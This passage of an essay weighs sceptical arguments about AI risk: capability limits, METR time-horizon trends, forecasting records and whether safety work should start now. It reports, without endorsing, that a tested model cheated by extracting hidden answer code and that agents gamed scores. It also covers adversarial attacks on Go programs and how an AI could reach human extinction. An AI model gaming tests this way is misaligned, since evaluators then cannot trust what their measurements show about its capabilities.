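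Pinker answered that a thousandfold increase in speed barely helps, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, and that scientists must still wait for experiments. Aaronson thought the first point did not fit the example, since a copy of Einstein would already have Einstein's knack for skipping bad theories, and this seems right. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, because particle accelerators and clinical trials take time however clever the scientists are. It does not apply to mathematics, which needs no experiments, and that may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly there.

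In February 2023 Pinker returned to the subject in the Harvard Gazette article *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*. For 25 years he had opened his psychology course by showing students that AI lacked common sense, and he had feared that ChatGPT would ruin the lecture. But when he asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, it replied that there was no information about noon. He took this as a sign that ChatGPT did not grasp that dead people stay dead. He said that the technology would improve, but doubted that it would do so exponentially, and he expected its blunders to become rarer without disappearing. He also said that we will probably always have devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not at others.

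The quarrel resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, saying that debates are a spectator sport and that bets on verifiable predictions would be better. He stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. But he admitted that he had underestimated language models and, according to the Chinese site ITHome, that he had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. The admission about the models was not entirely new, since he had granted in 2022 that GPT-3 refuted his intuitions. He still deserves credit for it, because few people in this debate have conceded anything.

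Alexander accused Pinker of doubting each generation of models in turn. Alexander granted that progress will level off one day, but argued that nobody has a good reason to expect that at the current level or just below the human one. His accusation overstates Pinker's certainty, since "perhaps, though I doubt it" is not a flat denial, but Pinker's doubts did turn out to be wrong each time.

On general intelligence, Alexander cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also cited a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that size is meaningless because some things are tall and others are wide, so no machine can be larger than a human. The conclusion is false, since a cruise ship is larger than a person. The joke is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent"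 means nothing, but a weaker one to Pinker's forecast of devices with uneven abilities. Alexander agrees that the forecast is accurate for now, but expects AI to overtake people eventually even at the things it is relatively bad at.

In November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, used the same argument against Alexander. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, which gave 2027 as the single most likely year, and Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away. Checking a forecaster's record is a fair test for either side. Pinker's own record on capability from 2022 and 2023 is poor, apart from his prediction that some blunders would survive. His argument that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate can't be checked this way yet, because no one has built a system that could test it.

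### Original mathematics

"Do something really new" was on Turing's list, and mathematics long seemed the safest example. The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that machines could never match human mathematicians. They relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A person can see that this statement is true, they argued, while a machine that follows the rules cannot prove it, so human insight must be more than following rules.

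Turing answered an early version of this argument in 1950. He wrote that every particular machine has such limits, but that people had only asserted that the human mind has none. The argument also requires the person to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody may be able to know that about a complicated system. Like the proof by Xu and colleagues, it sets a limit on machines without showing that people escape it.

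Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from proving important theorems that do have proofs. In 2022 Aaronson listed original mathematical proofs among the things that larger language models might or might not manage by 2030. In December 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts considered problems needing novel insight to be beyond AI's reach. Zvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of three hours of computing per problem. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

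This is the clearest defeat for any claim that a limit would last. The answers were not in the training text, because nobody knew them. Even if the machines only recombine known techniques, human mathematicians do a great deal of that too, and none of them had solved these problems. Defenders of Penrose can reply, perhaps correctly, that the systems prove theorems without understanding them, but this makes the argument a claim about the nature of minds, and premise 3 requires a claim about what machines can do.

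### How much a failure should change an estimate

Sceptics lost most of these contests, but that doesn't show that every limit is temporary. Bayes' rule is one way to weigh the evidence. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing the evidence if it is false.

Suppose someone starts with even odds that a particular failure reflects a lasting limit. A test of today's model would reveal the failure 95% of the time if the limit is lasting. But a temporary limit would also show up in today's model most of the time, say 80%. After one observation, the probability of a lasting limit is

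0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%.

The screenshot has moved the estimate by four percentage points. It shows that the limit exists, and both hypotheses already implied that.

Survival over time is much better evidence. Suppose a lasting limit has a 95% chance of showing up again in each new generation of models, and a temporary one only 30%. Starting from even odds, and treating the generations as independent, the probability after the failure has survived three of them is

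0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.30³) = 0.857 / (0.857 + 0.027) = 97%.

If the failure instead disappears in the first new generation, the probability falls from 50% to about 7%. It stays above zero because a model may have memorised a famous question and still be unable to answer others like it.

The 97% figure is sensitive to its assumptions, however. Whatever allows a temporary failure to survive one generation may help it survive the next. For example, companies that see no money in fixing letter counting this year may see none next year. If a temporary limit's chances of surviving three successive generations were 30%, 60% and 80%, the probability of a lasting limit would be 86%. A lower starting probability would also reduce the estimate. Someone who had seen newer systems answer Marcus's questions might start at 10%, and three generations at the original survival chances would raise that only to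 78%.

How people choose the failures also matters. If a critic collected 100 temporary failures, two or three would survive three generations by chance, and an article about only those would look impressive. The fair method is to name the failure first, then test each new generation of systems on new examples of it.

### Limits that have lasted

A few limits have held up well by that method. One is unreliability. Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that nobody could really trust GPT-3's output, and people still need to check important answers from its successors, although errors have become much rarer. Models also still make errors in long sequences of steps, at least when nobody splits up the task or checks the results. Physical skill has lagged too. LeCun asked in 2025 where his fully self-driving car and domestic robot were, and cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are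 easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse.

Perhaps the most stubborn limit is vulnerability to deliberate tricks, which more than a decade of larger networks and better training had not removed by 2024. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could make an image-recognition program mislabel it completely. Ten years later, researchers found a strategy that reliably beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, but that ordinary amateurs could beat. Marcus and Stuart Russell both pointed to this result in 2023 as a sign that current methods were missing something. In 2024 a team that included several of the same researchers tried three ways of protecting Go programs, and new attacks got past all of them.

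Vulnerability to trickery is the strongest candidate for a lasting limit of this kind of AI, but it offers little reassurance about catastrophe. The ability to resist trickery is a poor choice of X for premise 2, because strangers who can fool a powerful system may be able to use it for their own purposes.

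## What can be inferred from the pace of improvement

Most of the limits that sceptics called permanent have turned out to be temporary. That leaves the moderate reading of premise 3, which says that AI may acquire the missing ability one day but not soon. To defend it, a sceptic needs some measure of how fast AI is improving. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be.

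METR designed its measure partly to avoid saturation, which occurs when scores on a test are so near the maximum that they cannot show further progress. Developers replace saturated tests with harder ones, but scores on the old and new tests are not comparable, so there is no long trend to examine. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that can fill a working day. It then rated each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

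### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this is measured. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI model as an agent six times on each task. A program scores the answers, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

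Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, with a blurred region in between, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In a simple form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the model succeeds half the time. Finally, METR plots h for the leading models against their release dates and works out how long h takes to double.

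A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, though people often misread it as the time the AI worked. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The even chance of success applies to two-hour tasks as a group, not to each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would often be much quicker.

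METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-3, released in 2020, at about nine seconds. The figure for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, was about 30 seconds, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The table continues the series, mostly with figures from METR's early 2026 revision, which used 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
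|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | Too wide to be useful |

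The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that when the staff warn about extreme noise, "we really mean it".

Cheating has made the measurement harder still. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated runs where the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. In November METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the warning that these capabilities are also getting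 harder to measure.

### What the doubling time implies

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. If one counts only the models released since 2023, METR's revised figure is 131 days, or 4.3 months. This matters more than it might seem to. Suppose the horizon starts at five hours, which is roughly where Claude Opus 4.5 was. Two years later it would be

5 × 2^(24/7) ≈ 54 hours

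if it doubles every 7 months, but

5 × 2^(24/4.3) ≈ 240 hours

if it doubles every 4.3 months. In 40-hour weeks, that is the difference between a task of just over one week and a task of six. METR also gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. At that rate the answer would be about 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of full-time work.

Errors in the starting point matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That equals 1.2 doublings, so at 4.3 months per doubling, it would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

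However, according to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models made the easier increase in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up in those years. It can't explain the rise from one hour to about 12 the following year. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI also found a speed-up in several measures at around the time reasoning models appeared, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

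Forecasts of this kind can go out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In a follow-up on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that the January forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

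Cotra's forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year could still prove right, but reaching it from 12 hours would take only one more doubling, and ten months remained. Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She now guessed that the figure would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, on tasks that METR might struggle to build.

Cotra also wondered whether the measure would stay meaningful. A month-long project usually splits into parts that different people can do at once, much as an arithmetic test with a hundred questions is a hundred very short tasks. So agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by having some agents assign work to others. Cotra thought this probably would not fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might be a two-month task.

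Growth could also speed up because AI now helps to build AI. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so their finding does not simply reflect the expectations of people worried about AI.

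The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Either they overestimate their productivity or much of the extra work does not lead to better models.

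### Exponential growth bias

People who have never seen METR's chart may underestimate where the trend leads, because people tend to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps doubling. This tendency is called exponential growth bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value after another five years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

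Joris Lammers and colleagues ran three studies of the same bias in the United States in late March 2020, when coronavirus cases were doubling every few days. In the first, people asked to describe how cases had grown tended to describe steady growth, as if each day had added a similar number. In the other two, the researchers told some participants about this mistake and how to avoid it. Those participants gave higher estimates of future cases and were more supportive of social distancing. Instruction can therefore help, at least when people have a concrete case in front of them.

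There does not seem to be a published experiment on whether people make this mistake about AI. It would be surprising if they did not, but the bias is to underestimate growth that continues, and no psychological experiment can show that AI's growth will continue. Cotra's error was different, because Cotra knew the trend was exponential and was mainly unsure of the rate.

### Why the curve might not continue

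Hubert Dreyfus, the early critic of chess programs, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success in AI research as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Measurements of the monkey's height would show steady gains, even though climbing could never get it to the moon.

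The fallacy is a danger whenever a chart measures one ability and the forecaster cares about another. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are fairly close to X in premise 3 if X is breaking into computer networks, but progress on them may not lead to the ability to run a secret operation among suspicious people for a year.

Even when a chart measures the right thing, growth can level off. Airliners went from about 100 miles an hour in the 1920s to nearly 600 around 1960, and today's are no faster. Many technologies follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. On such a curve, growth falls below the exponential rate by a fraction equal to the current level divided by the ceiling. If the horizon is 12 hours, growth would be about 1% slower than exponential with a ceiling of 1,000 hours,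 and 12% slower with a ceiling of 100 hours. That difference is too small to detect when the measured horizon could be anywhere between 5 and 66 hours.

METR says it has seen no evidence of a slowdown and that an exponential fits its data much better than a straight line. That is a good reason not to claim that AI has hit a wall, but a weaker reason to believe any particular figure for 2028, because a curve that levels off much later would have fit the data so far just as well. Companies also cannot keep multiplying their spending on chips every year, although better methods may make up for some of the lost growth.

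Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone, because its tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR itself lists several ways in which the tasks differ from ordinary work. They can all be scored automatically, few penalise a mistake heavily, and none involve other agents who might cooperate or compete. Witkin's criticism of the human times mostly affects the level of the curve rather than its slope. The criticism of the tasks is more serious, because AI could be improving more slowly at everything the tasks leave out.

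Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that success half the time is a low bar. Under METR's formula with β = 1, a model's horizon at 80% success is a quarter of its horizon at 50%. That ratio is about right for Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon Naam puts at four hours. The same curve would give the model a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95% success and about 10 minutes at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, so these figures are only extrapolations. They support Marcus's point about reliability, but if the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon doubles as quickly as the others.

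AI looks less capable in newer evidence from real workplaces than in METR's chart. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Some of METR's November tasks called for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

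Naam makes this case most forcefully, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI's work inside their own companies. Naam calculates that AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Projections from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to a project, and an expert on the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the projections three or four times as long as Naam's figures.

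If growth continued at the same rate, even a 33-fold gap would not last long. Closing it would take about five doublings, which is about 22 months at 4.3 months per doubling, or just under three years at 7 months per doubling. Naam anticipates this reply and answers that growth is also slower, at least for the 80% horizon at OpenAI between June and October 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports different results for harder tasks. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve with β = 1 applied to the two-to-four-hour tasks, the horizon would have nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months, which is close to METR's rate since 2023. So agents may be getting better at difficult work quite quickly while remaining unreliable at short,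 routine jobs. Their success also varies with the kind of job, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing some of the software that serves models to users.

OpenAI's agents completed about half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, while METR's estimate for GPT-5 had reached 3.6 hours in August 2025. The tasks and the ways of timing them differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that performance on real work lags METR's estimates by a little over a year.

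### Forecasts that came too early

Sceptics have made failed predictions about AI, but so have many people who expected rapid progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 1958 he and a colleague had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

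Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because it was completely obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was much less wrong about what the software would be able to do than about whether hospitals would still need radiologists. AI did become good at detecting many things in medical images, but radiologists also talk to doctors, decide which scans to do and take responsibility for the result, and hospitals were still short of them in the mid-2020s.

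Driverless cars are another example. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they arrived years later than their promoters expected and spread one city at a time. Marcus's complaint about 50% success applies here too, because cars that worked in most conditions came long before cars that a company could trust without a driver.

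These failures justify some suspicion of confidently predicted dates. They are weaker evidence against METR's chart, because Simon and Minsky had no comparable series of measurements and were mostly extrapolating from a few impressive programs. A better test is *AI 2027*, which forecast a specific curve on roughly METR's scale.

When GPT-5 appeared, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's estimate that it could do 25-minute tasks with 80% success. Another user replied that the scenario's fastest curve showed four-hour tasks by the end of 2025, and that this was strong evidence against the scenario. By late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, estimated that artificial general intelligence would arrive around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Claude Mythos Preview reached four-hour tasks in spring 2026, only a few months late. Naam estimates that the original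 scenario was still too high by a factor of more than 100 on real research tasks. But according to Zvi, METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled put AI's contribution to research several months ahead of the scenario.

The scenario was therefore slightly too fast in one respect, far too fast in another and, on METR's evidence, slightly too slow in a third. This doesn't clearly vindicate either side. But the forum user's inference failed because being eight or ten times below an exponential curve meant being only about three doublings behind.

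### AI as a normal technology

The best argument for "not soon" does not require AI to remain weak. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects the world mainly through its use, which takes decades to spread even if the methods improve quickly. Companies must build products, people must learn to use them, and institutions must change how they work.

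Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need for safety also slows the development and use of AI. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They contrast driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve with practice, but each round on real roads has to be safe enough to permit, so their development has taken more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI must learn from experiments on people or organisations.

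They also argue that having used AI is very different from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Consistent with this, a 2026 study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was evidently not the only thing limiting software output. Still, 30% more releases is a big change for one technology to make in a few years.

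The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that the speed of adoption depends on the most aggressive users, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one survey found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without asking their institutions. The group also rejects the lesson drawn from the long delay in driverless cars. It argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the delay shows that current AI needs far more data than people do, and that nobody has shown this must remain true.

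Both points have some merit, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. The part of the reply about AI companies matters more for AI risk. These companies are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and eager to adopt it, so the obstacles in hospitals hardly apply to them. If AI speeds up their AI research, capabilities could change a great deal before the rest of the economy has adjusted to the previous generation of systems.

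Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which AI starts to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase will be gradual but points out that exponential growth is gradual too. It compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely. The two sides disagree about how steep the increase will be. OpenAI's figures give some support to each side, since agents now complete nearly half of the mid-length research tasks but people remain central to the work.

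In a joint essay in late 2025, members of both teams agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive. By November 2026, Kokotajlo was saying that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Kapoor, commenting on METR's new tasks that month, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work and wanted much more research of the same kind.

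### What forecasters expect

Kokotajlo's timeline is near one end of a very wide range. Cotra said in the same weeks that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. According to Mother Jones, people who fear an AI takeover more commonly give a timeline of a few years and consider next year a serious possibility.

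Larger panels give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Someone who defends "not soon" can fairly cite those dates, which should count for more than one researcher's alarm. But the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic, and some of its members would probably give earlier dates now. The milestone is also stricter than premise 2 requires, because an AI could attack computer networks for weeks, or do most of the work of designing its successor, without being able to outperform nine out of ten tax lawyers.

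## Whether it is too early to act

Forecasts for dangerous AI range from next year to the middle of the century or later. Someone who believes the later dates can accept that the danger is real and still think there is nothing useful to do about it yet, which is premise 4. The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview in Splinter, Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but for now the work was "just not productive". He worried more about machines taking people's jobs.

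Ng kept using the comparison, but his reasons shifted a little. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he stressed that AI was still very limited and that nobody had even landed on Mars. In *AI's Promise and Risks*, Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) quote a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". The comparison therefore implies that the danger is far off, that work on it now would be useless, and that people will get enough warning to start later.

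One of these claims can be true even if another is false. A distant danger can need early work if the work is slow. If early work is useless, that is reassuring only if a warning will come in time, because otherwise there would never be a good time to start.

### Russell's reply

In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell answered that the right time to start depends both on when the problem will arrive and on how long safeguards take to prepare (the lead time). If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start building a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. Russell also rejected the comparison with Mars, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He suggested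 comparing AI development instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

Russell is right about lead time, but his asteroid is certain to hit. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use asteroids to argue the opposite, pointing out that society spends relatively little on preventing an impact because one is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. The two asteroids differ mainly in probability, so neither comparison settles much until someone has estimated the probability of the danger from AI.

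Ng's claim that the danger is hundreds of years away looks much weaker than it did in 2015. His evidence was that translation programs of the time, trained on nearly all the matching English and Chinese text in the world, translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Ng inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different methods. He may have been right, but one such method arrived only two years later, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it on translation.

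### Waiting for an alarm

The view that there is plenty of time depends on people recognising when to begin, and Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they won't. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time.

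Yudkowsky argues that people check whether others look worried, while those others are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but none that would work like a fire alarm, because people would be able to dispute each one.

He also argued that experts judge how far away an invention is by how hard their own work feels. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One said that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out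 what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best result at the time was 50% to 60%. A few months later a new system got about 70%, which was still below 80% but much closer.

Stories like Wright's are memorable because the forecast was so wrong, and Yudkowsky admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. In MetaFilter's discussion thread of the same title (2017), one reader objected that AI had the opposite history, having been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The objection is fair, and the failed predictions of Simon and Minsky support it. Together, these cases suggest that experts' estimates are unreliable in both directions, which makes them a poor basis either for expecting a timely warning or for being sure that the danger is close.

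The prediction of endless dispute has held up well so far. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics near the end pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots have since become good at conversation, but people still disagree about whether AGI is near. They also disagree about the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI called a warning shot and Kaplan called negligence.

Perhaps society could build an alarm by choosing a milestone in advance and practising the response. One reader of the essay suggested this might help, remarking that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni similarly proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show human-level AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion, points out that this works only if there is ample time between the canaries and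 AGI. Choosing the milestone and planning the response would also have to be done early, so someone who relies on an alarm cannot consistently hold that there is nothing to do yet.

### Rutherford and Szilard

The history of nuclear energy is a good test of both the warning and the value of early work. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one reaction set off further reactions.

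*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, defends Rutherford's remark as reasonable in context. He was discussing reactions triggered by a beam of protons, which would be a hopeless way to generate power. One newspaper reported that he limited the claim to existing means and knowledge. By that account, he was ruling out atomic power only for the time being, which is easy to remember as ruling it out forever.

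Rutherford may not have been as calm as he sounded. The post cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. If so, an outsider who was reassured by the world's leading expert was relying on a claim that the expert did not fully believe.

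Physicists did get a clear sign in January 1939, when news broke that uranium atoms could split. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction before then. Within about a week of the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each seen the possibility. But seeing the possibility did not mean expecting it to work. Yudkowsky recounts that Fermi was 90% confident that year that uranium could not sustain such a reaction. Fermi himself produced one in Chicago in December 1942.

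Governments reacted more slowly. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but Ord reports that the American programme then spent three years under a badly run committee with few resources. The committee's head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to the scientists. About six and a half years passed between the news of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the United States wasted nearly half of that time.

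Szilard had a head start of more than five years on almost everyone else, but his early work achieved surprisingly little. *New report* (2015) summarises a study of that work by Katja Grace for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky helped found the institute, which had good reason to hope that Szilard had succeeded. Szilard's secret 1934 patent didn't stop the idea from spreading or bring it to the military's attention. He persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results until Joliot-Curie refused, and several countries started weapons programmes after Joliot-Curie published. The secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that project was far behind for other reasons. The letter to Roosevelt led to a government committee, which doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

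Early work can also backfire. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that Szilard was later glad he had not begun searching for the chain reaction while in Britain, because the results might have given Germany the bomb first.

Early work on AI has a mixed record too. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited several papers as evidence that people could already do something useful. One was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had published the year before. It discussed systems that get a high score without doing what their designers wanted. OpenAI's agents behaved this way in July 2026, so the paper had identified a real problem, but ten years of research had not solved it.

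### Checkpoints

Several smaller warnings might be enough if there is no single clear one. Richards and colleagues argue that AI could cause human extinction only after passing a series of "natural checkpoints" where people could intervene. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, and would do so until mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without human workers. That is a long way off because robotics is developing much more slowly than software. A superintelligent AI could also kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that it could control. Richards and colleagues want some research on the risk of extinction from AI to continue, but they object to making that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

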